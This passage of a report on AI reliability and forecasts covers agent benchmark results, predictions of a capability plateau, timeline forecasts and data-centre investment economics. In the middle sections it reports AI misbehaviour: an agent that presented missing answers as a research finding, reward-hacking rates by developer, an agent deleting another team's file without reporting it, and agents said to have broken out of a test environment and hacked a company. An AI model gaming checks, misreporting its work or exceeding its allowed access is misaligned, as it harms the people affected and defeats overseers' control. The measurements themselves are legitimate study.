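Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. These models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not at identifying which tasks they got wrong. Some GAIA scores are better, though, and the most reliable agent on that test has a discrimination score of 0.80, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

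The tracker's most accurate agent solves 80.0% of its tasks, but its discrimination score is 0.54, barely better than chance. Its Brier score, on a scale where higher is better, is 0.81, and it would have scored 0.84 by giving 80% confidence on every task. Only three of the 15 agents scored better than they would have by giving their own average success rate every time. Asking an agent how confident it is is therefore a poor way to decide which of its work to check. Other methods might do better, such as training a separate model to predict failures, but Rabanser and colleagues used self-assessment because it is the only method available to most customers.

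### Robustness and rule-following

Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but the fault test seems fairly mild. In the team's published pseudocode, a fault affects 20% of tool calls, and the software retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so the agent would have to handle an error in only about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults and format changes they tested covered only part of what agents meet in real use.

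Reworded instructions caused more trouble, with scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Several models did much worse on GAIA when the instructions contained typos and abbreviations. A misreading can do more damage on GAIA, where an agent may start a different web search and move further from the answer with each step, than on τ-bench, where it has only a few valid actions to choose from.

Newer models broke far fewer rules, and their most common remaining violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's average severity on τ-bench was somewhat above the midpoint of their scale.

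### Which parts improved fastest?

Accuracy and reliability have different units, so comparing their speeds requires a common measure. One option is the share of the distance to a perfect score that newer models have covered. Three of the tracker's pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give enough detail to calculate it:

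| Measure on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Share of the shortfall removed, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 74% |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 36% | 95% | 94% | About 90% |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | About 85% |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | About 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | About 30% |
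| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | None |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | About 60% |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the last column exaggerates how much the best models improved. The differences between the rows are more informative. On this test, rule-following and calibration improved faster than accuracy, while discrimination and outcome consistency improved more slowly. Robustness started so close to its maximum that it could barely improve.

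The overall score averages these very different trends. Predictability accounted for more than four-fifths of the gain in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. Part of that gain comes from greater accuracy alone, because an agent that always gave 100% confidence would have a Brier score equal to its success rate. The overall score can therefore overstate progress, because predictability can rise with accuracy even if the agent's confidence ratings are no more informative. It can also understate progress, because one of its other two parts can hardly rise.

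On GAIA, overall reliability barely improved over the two years, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GAIA's open-ended searches for information resemble much office work more closely than τ-bench's airline booking tasks do, so the weak result on GAIA is worrying and matters more than the gains on τ-bench.

### Would enough capability make agents reliable?

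Rabanser and colleagues reject the view that greater capability will make agents reliable, at least until agents are close to perfect. The tracker's figures partly support both sides. Across the 15 agents, more capable agents are clearly more reliable by this measure, with a correlation of about 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But reliability rises by only about 0.026 for every ten-point increase in accuracy, and part of that rise comes from the Brier score's built-in link to accuracy.

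At similar levels of accuracy, the differences can be considerable. Three agents solve about half their tasks:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Calibration | Robustness to reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The most accurate of the three agents is the least reliable. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose the agent whose success depends most on how customers phrase their requests. The four most accurate agents on the tracker have much closer overall scores, from 0.84 to 0.87, although their discrimination still ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. So greater capability seems to bring greater reliability, but slowly, and it doesn't consistently bring useful warnings of failure.

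### How much weight can the study bear?

Two tests cover only a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks are few. The difference in outcome consistency between GPT-5.2 (0.80) and GPT-5.5 (0.83) could easily be due to chance. The team also ran each test with only one agent setup, so it can't say how much improving the software around the model would help. It set the temperature to zero where it could, which probably made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Different weights for the overall score would also be reasonable.

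The study is too small to measure rare disasters. With five runs of each of 26 tasks, an agent that did something catastrophic once in a thousand runs would have an 88% chance of completing all 130 without doing so. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers in such fields usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this definition to agents yet, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure or what range of conditions an agent should handle. They present their measures as a first step.

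The newest models in the study date from May 2026, so it says nothing about GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested some of those later models on the work of its own staff. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues graded the results against lists of requirements they would apply to a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

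The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphic style and then produced a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. The second failure is worse because a reader can see that a chart is cluttered but might believe the finding.

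In the November round, Hong again found that no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor on the task of analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important results. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have agents check their own work.

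A model can score 82% on average without producing any acceptable work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. Hong and colleagues point out that a person still needs to find and fix each mistake in partly finished work.

The test measures the quality of finished work rather than how much it varies between runs, so it can't show a reliability plateau by itself. It also tends to hide improvement. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that models master, only tasks that no model does well enough will remain. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points between them, though OpenAI's newer model scored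 no higher than its older one.

### Cheating varies between developers

An agent can also meet a test's literal requirements without doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens. Its reward-hacking test runs agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

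| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models, the seven with the lowest cheating rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Google's models differed widely from one another, with rates ranging at least from 8.0% to 62.8%.

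Some developers have got the cheating rate down to about 1% while others remain above 50%, so the problem probably depends heavily on how they train their models and isn't a fixed limit of the technology. This is in tension with the "industry-wide plateau" that Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton inferred from finding similar overall reliability in models from the three big developers.

A low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Cheating also makes it riskier to rerun an agent until its work passes a check, because each attempt gives the agent another chance to pass by cheating.

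### Errors on easy questions

Concern about capable but unreliable models predates agents. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several families of models, including GPT, on problems such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Larger and more heavily trained models got more answers right, but they still made mistakes on questions that people found easy, so no question was easy enough for users to safely skip checking the answer. These models also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible, and people often failed to notice the errors.

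Some of this has changed. The latest GPT model in that study was GPT-4, which predated reasoning training. That training has made simple slips in arithmetic and spelling much rarer. The factual tests show that some developers have also reversed the trend towards answering everything. Mollick (2026), who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its uneven performance is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one experienced user's impression, but it agrees with Epoch's results, where the typical failures involved judgement.

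The simple errors have faded, but there is still no safe zone of tasks easy enough to trust models with. Agents that sometimes complete tasks that take a person a day still fail on a noticeable share of those that take an hour. Their discrimination scores are near 0.5, so their confidence ratings often don't help to identify the failures. People may also find a misjudged research conclusion harder to spot than a wrong sum.

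### Is it a plateau?

The term "reliability plateau" overstates the evidence so far. On τ-bench, agents now break far fewer rules and give much better calibrated confidence ratings than in 2024. METR's 80% time horizons, though very uncertain, have grown at about the same rate as its 50% horizons, which would be unlikely if reliability on existing tasks had stalled.

The term "plateau" fits open-ended work better. On GAIA, overall reliability hardly moved in two years, and agents became no better at discrimination, which means telling their successes from their failures. But one test and 15 models are too little evidence to establish a lasting halt, and Rabanser and colleagues think that developers may not have trained for consistency and discrimination yet. Calibration improved quickly, perhaps because developers did work on it. If they now train for discrimination and it still doesn't improve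 on open-ended tasks, the case for a plateau will be much stronger.

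## How have predictions of a plateau fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

The idea that models would become more capable without becoming more trustworthy predates ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT's release, sceptics have predicted various kinds of plateau, and optimists have promised dependable AI by dates that have passed. Both groups have been wrong often enough to make current forecasts hard to accept without question.

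### The wall of 2022

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, made the best-known argument for a plateau in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). GPT-3 was then the leading language model. When Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank the mixture and died. Marcus also cited research from Google and DeepMind in which larger models wrote more fluently but made little or no progress on truthfulness and common sense.

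Marcus argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as comprehension. He added that the laws are only observed regularities and could stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He wrote that scaling was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and he wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which uses explicit rules as ordinary software does. The essay didn't say when progress would halt or what measure would show that it had.

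Many prominent researchers ridiculed Marcus's essay. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. That claim is narrower than the title suggests, and it is still unresolved.

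### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In late 2024 some people in the industry began to say similar things. The investor Marc Andreessen said that adding chips at the same rate had stopped making models more intelligent, and Amir Efrati of The Information reported that GPT improvements were slowing down, based on OpenAI's next model, Orion. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus took both as proof that the gains from scaling were running out.

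OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It got a lukewarm reception because it was very expensive to run and reasoning models beat it in mathematics and code. But GPT-4.5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4o, so scaling hadn't failed, although reasoning training had brought a larger gain in o1.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Many users were disappointed because they had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and some missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. But the release did not mark the start of a capability plateau. The 50% time horizon measured by METR more than tripled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the following February.

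### Scoring the sceptics' claims separately

The claim that pure scaling would bring weaker gains has held up fairly well. After 2024, developers relied much more on reasoning training and inference compute, as they would if larger pre-training runs alone no longer brought enough improvement. Still, the phrase "running out" was too strong, since the best models of 2026 also predict text better than their predecessors.

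Marcus was right for several years that hallucination would persist. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023), Marcus saw no reason to expect a solution soon, and the most accurate models of late 2025 still gave wrong answers to 39–49% of Artificial Analysis' difficult factual questions. By late 2024 Marcus was making a stronger claim, that there was no principled solution for systems that handle only the statistics of language, without explicit facts and tools for reasoning about them. The share of wrong answers has since fallen to about 12% for Claude Fable 5.2, which counts against the stronger claim, although hallucination is far from solved. The claim may also not cover models that search documents or run code, because they do use such tools.

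Progress didn't stall. In the 2022 essay, Marcus pointed to a contest at the dungeon game NetHack, in which the best rule-based program had beaten the best deep-learning entry by 3 to 1. The dungeon is new in every game, and Marcus thought neural networks would keep struggling with such novelty. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against that. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

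The claim that AI needs symbols is harder to judge. Today's agents are neural networks that constantly use ordinary software, and developers train them with programs that check proofs and run tests. Marcus could fairly call this a hybrid. But the network still chooses which tool to use and what to do with the result, which the essay's critics could count in favor of deep learning.

Marcus's financial predictions have done worse so far. In 2023 he wrote that revenue from generative AI, then rumoured to be hundreds of millions of dollars a year, might never be enough to justify valuations. In late 2024 he expected price wars to keep revenue low. By July 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $100 billion a year. It is not yet clear whether that will repay the investment.

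Marcus (2025) gave a more careful warning in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He accepted that letting models reason for longer would help for a while, but noted that developers kept demonstrating it on mathematics and code, where they could generate large amounts of checked data. He doubted that it would work as well on open-ended, real-world problems. This warning has held up better than the wall essay. Mathematics and code did improve fastest, and the weak results on GAIA and on Epoch AI's own research tasks are the kind he expected. He also made at least one precise prediction for 2025, that no single AI system would solve more than four of the difficult tasks on a list he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly exercise in grading forecasts, marks it correct.

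### Sceptics who expect a different kind of AI

Several other prominent sceptics expect something else to replace language models, but don't predict a general halt in progress. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in 2025 that large language models would not be "representative of the leading edge of AI for more than a decade". He objects that they learn by imitating human text instead of from the consequences of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, thinks models generalise much worse than people do, and in 2025 he estimated that AI that learns as well as a human was five to twenty years away. LeCun, who had mocked the wall essay, also became a critic of language models, mainly because he thinks text teaches them too little about the physical world.

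These views are compatible with each other and with some years of rapid progress. Nobody can check Sutton's prediction until about 2035, and Sutskever's range extends to 2045. If Sutton and Sutskever are right, language models could plateau while AI as a whole keeps improving. Reasoning training already addresses part of Sutton's objection by rewarding models for the results of their attempts, though only on problems that developers can score.

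### Promises from the optimists

In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this forecast as missed. In September 2026 it listed 11 well-known forecasts, of which five had been settled. Only one of these had come true, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

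Two of the missed forecasts were directly about AI doing dependable work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In the third, Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk then said that superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure". Less than four weeks of 2026 remain.

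In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, made one of the few dated predictions about hallucination. He said developers would largely eliminate it by 2025, but they didn't. In 2025 he said AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. The longest horizons reported so far are about a working week, at a 50% success rate.

Whether some forecasts came true depends on the success rate required. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, but he didn't specify how often they had to get the work right. At a 50% success rate, METR's estimate had passed eight hours by February. At 80%, the best model METR had measured by early May managed tasks of about three hours.

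Several missed forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when the best score was about 37%. Eleven months later, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and AI solved one about nine months later. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) suggests a rule of thumb that what company leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18.

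### Forecasters who expected too little

Survey forecasts have fared differently from the famous promises. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey whose results Epoch AI analysed. Many of them were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts were close on several tests and too low on revenue. Forecasts in later surveys of other groups were further off.

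| Question | Who forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | AI experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
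| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found the same fault in his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. The score was already 94% in September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster progress continued.

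The two records conflict less than they seem to. As *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges, people who make bold public predictions are more likely to expect dramatic progress. Their boldest predictions are about broad abilities, such as doing any job or being smarter than any human, while the surveys mostly asked about automatically scored tests. Survey forecasters have therefore underestimated progress on checkable tasks, and well-known optimists have been too optimistic about when AI would do whole jobs. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

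Accurate predictions of benchmark scores are only limited evidence that a forecaster is right about the long run. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups made fairly similar predictions about the tests but disagreed about what high scores would lead to.

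### Cotra's revision

Cotra, who had come third among those 421 forecasters, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low estimate of 15 hours and a high one of 40. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra went higher because recent progress had been faster.

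Seven weeks later she wrote that this forecast already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, with ten months of the year left. The error range on that figure was enormous, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

The horizon reported in mid-November, about a working week (40 hours), is at the top of her January range but well short of 100 hours. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach only about 53 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast was therefore too low, and her March forecast may prove too high. Both comparisons are rough, because METR has changed its tasks since then and the 40-hour figure loosely summarizes results with wide error margins.

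### The AI Futures Project and Sentinel

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superhuman. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, though its median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

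The group's dates have moved a good deal. In 2025, one version of its model, using Eli Lifland's preferred settings, predicted a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also began to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would indicate an automated coder.

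The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as an AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

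METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before influenced the forecasters most. They took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. So either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high, and they mostly revised the model. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. METR's range for the speed-up was wide, so the November forecast depends heavily on an uncertain number from one company.

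The forecasting group Sentinel has also brought forward its forecast for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system has to be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

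The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming that it does happen this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports often drop that condition, but it matters. Half of 80% is only 40%, so experts gave roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and they wouldn't reach even odds until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it multiplies medians from separate questions.)

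The same panel underestimated near-term progress, expecting the 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the poll had closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts expected 80% success on eight-hour tasks by about 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months from May 2026, it would pass eight hours by about March 2027.

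### Why the dates are decades apart

Much of the gap comes from definitions. A superhuman AI researcher needs to excel at one kind of work, whose results a computer can often score. The institute's AGI has to beat nearly all professionals in every desk occupation, from tax law to social work, at a limited cost, so falling short in a single occupation would delay it. But Sentinel's "superhuman AI" and the AI Futures Project's expert-beating AI are broad too, so definitions can't explain the whole gap.

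The institute's panel answered six months before METR's estimate for Anthropic and before most of the year's advances in mathematics, so some of its members would presumably give earlier dates now. But even if the panel moved its forecast from 2050 to 2040, that would still be 12 years later than 2028.

Forecasters disagree most deeply about whether AI-assisted research will compound, with each generation of models helping to build a better one sooner. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters disagreed widely about how much automated research would speed up progress. The AI Futures Project's nearest date for a superhuman researcher, a median of February 2027, depends mostly on the recent pace of progress. Several of the project's simple methods extend recent trends without any further speed-up, and they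 still give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Adding compounding, in the version of the model that matches METR's estimate, brings the median forward to February 2027. A forecaster who expects the recent pace to fade could therefore reject the 2027 date without rejecting compounding. Compounding matters more for the next step, from superhuman research to beating experts at everything.

### What chance do forecasters give a plateau?

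*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a published probability of a plateau. In its survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the public 40.8% and superforecasters 45.0%. People who work in AI or AI policy disagreed most among themselves, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 16.5% to 60%.

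Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI improves enough to write literature reviews like a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. But respondents had only three choices, so anyone who expected a complete stall had to choose "slow". An ability also counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability. Someone who expected models in 2030 to attempt almost anything but fail unpredictably would therefore also have good reason to choose "slow".

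In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published experts' answers to an earlier version of this question, with figures of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. It first described these as probabilities, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The two can be very different. If everyone were sure that 28% of the panel would choose "slow", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute changed its wording after readers objected. Karger and colleagues instead asked for the probability that experts would choose each scenario.

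The other forecasts give only a ceiling, which is the chance they leave for their milestone not arriving:

| Forecast | Published or polled | Answer | Most it leaves for a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | 38.6% for slow progress by 2030 | About 39% for one at or below the "slow" level |
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | October 2025 to February 2026 | 45.0% for slow progress by 2030 | 45% for one at or below the "slow" level |
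| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | 80% for AGI before 2100 | About 20% for one short of AGI that lasts all century |
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | More likely than not in 2027 | Under 50% for one that prevents it in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI that beats top experts | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% for one that prevents it before 2028 |
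| Sentinel | November 2026 | About 2028 | None, since a date alone gives no odds |

The true figures must be lower than most of these ceilings, because progress could continue quickly and still miss a milestone. For example, the remaining 35–65% in Lifland and colleagues' forecasts includes the possibility that AI beats top experts in 2029, which would not be a plateau. The ceilings also don't count temporary halts. Language models could stop improving in 2028 and a new method could take fifteen years to arrive, and AGI could still come by 2050, the institute's median date.

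Karger and colleagues' figures would probably be lower today if they covered only capability. By November 2026, agents were reportedly finishing week-long software tasks about half the time, and those tasks are much longer than the day-long jobs in the slow scenario. It is much less clear whether agents meet the requirement for human-level reliability. No published survey gives a separate probability for a reliability plateau.

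## What would a plateau do to investment?

Companies have to decide what to build before forecasters agree on whether AI will plateau. A data centre ordered now may not open until 2028, so its owners have to guess how much people will pay for AI by then. The largest technology firms are spending as if revenue will keep growing fast, and that growth depends partly on better models.

### The money at stake

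Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of GDP. In a Brookings Institution paper, *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) tracked the worldwide capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. Together they spent about $97 billion in 2020. By 2025 the yearly total had passed $400 billion, and projections for 2026 put it above $800 billion. That would be more than the cash their operations bring in, for the first time.

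Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion and that the US AI buildout will take $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. Most of that money is still unspent, so a plateau in the next year or two would probably stop many projects before construction began.

The companies now borrow much more than they used to. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, had within two years gone from issuing under 1% of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) to issuing 10%. Hyperscalers also rent data centres that other investors own. An infrastructure fund might set up a separate company that borrows from private lenders, builds a data centre and leases it to a single hyperscaler.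 Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements can hide payments that a company will owe only if something goes wrong.

Some suppliers also invest in their customers. Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and to provide another $105 billion towards an OpenAI data centre, according to Landymore (2026), in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*. OpenAI will spend much of that money on Nvidia's chips. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, described an IMF review of 14 such circular deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

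The companies at the core of the boom have been profitable so far, according to IMF findings reported by 后 (2026) in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*. Profits from AI itself are much harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, but other companies own most of the equipment the two developers use and have to recover its cost from what they and other customers pay.

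### What the equipment has to earn

If a piece of equipment earns the same amount every year of its life, the amount that just repays its investors is:

yearly earnings needed = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

K is the cost of the equipment, r is the cost of capital (the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require) and n is the number of years the equipment stays useful. At a 10% cost of capital, $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years must earn about $26 billion a year after electricity, staff and repairs. If the equipment lasts only three years, the figure rises to $40 billion. A higher cost of capital has a smaller effect. At 15%, the five-year figure is $30 billion.

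About two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus goes on computing equipment, and the rest pays for land, buildings and power. If the buildings and power systems last 20 years, the formula gives these totals:

| Investment | Yearly earnings needed if equipment lasts 5 years | If it lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of equipment alone | $26 billion | $40 billion |
| A one-gigawatt campus ($41 billion) | $9 billion | $13 billion |
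| The five companies' 2026 spending ($800 billion) | $172 billion | $246 billion |
| Their 2025 and 2026 spending together ($1.2 trillion) | $258 billion | $369 billion |

Even the lower figure for the two years together is more than two and a half times what OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in by July, and their revenue has to cover much more than equipment. The comparison overstates the gap in some ways, because the five companies also build warehouses and ordinary cloud services, use AI in their own products and have other AI customers. Some of the equipment they are paying for in 2026 also isn't running yet. But adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to the developers' would count some money twice, since a dollar that a customer pays OpenAI may then go to Microsoft to rent computers.

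The investment looks much better if revenue keeps growing as fast as it did in early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue of $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025, and by July OpenAI and Anthropic alone had more than three times that. If half of AI revenue is left to pay for equipment and buildings, revenue would have to reach about $516 billion a year to support the two years of spending, roughly five times the July figure. At the pace of early 2026, that would take about ten months. At 30% a year, which would be excellent growth in most industries, it would take more than six years, and most of the equipment would have worn out or become obsolete by then.

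A plateau could cause large losses even if nobody stopped using AI, because owners can barely break even with fast growth, and moderate growth would come too late to pay for the equipment they have already bought.

### From slower growth to losses

Share prices would probably react first, because they depend on profits many years ahead. A simple formula for the value of a company whose profits grow steadily is:

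value = next year's profit / (r − g)

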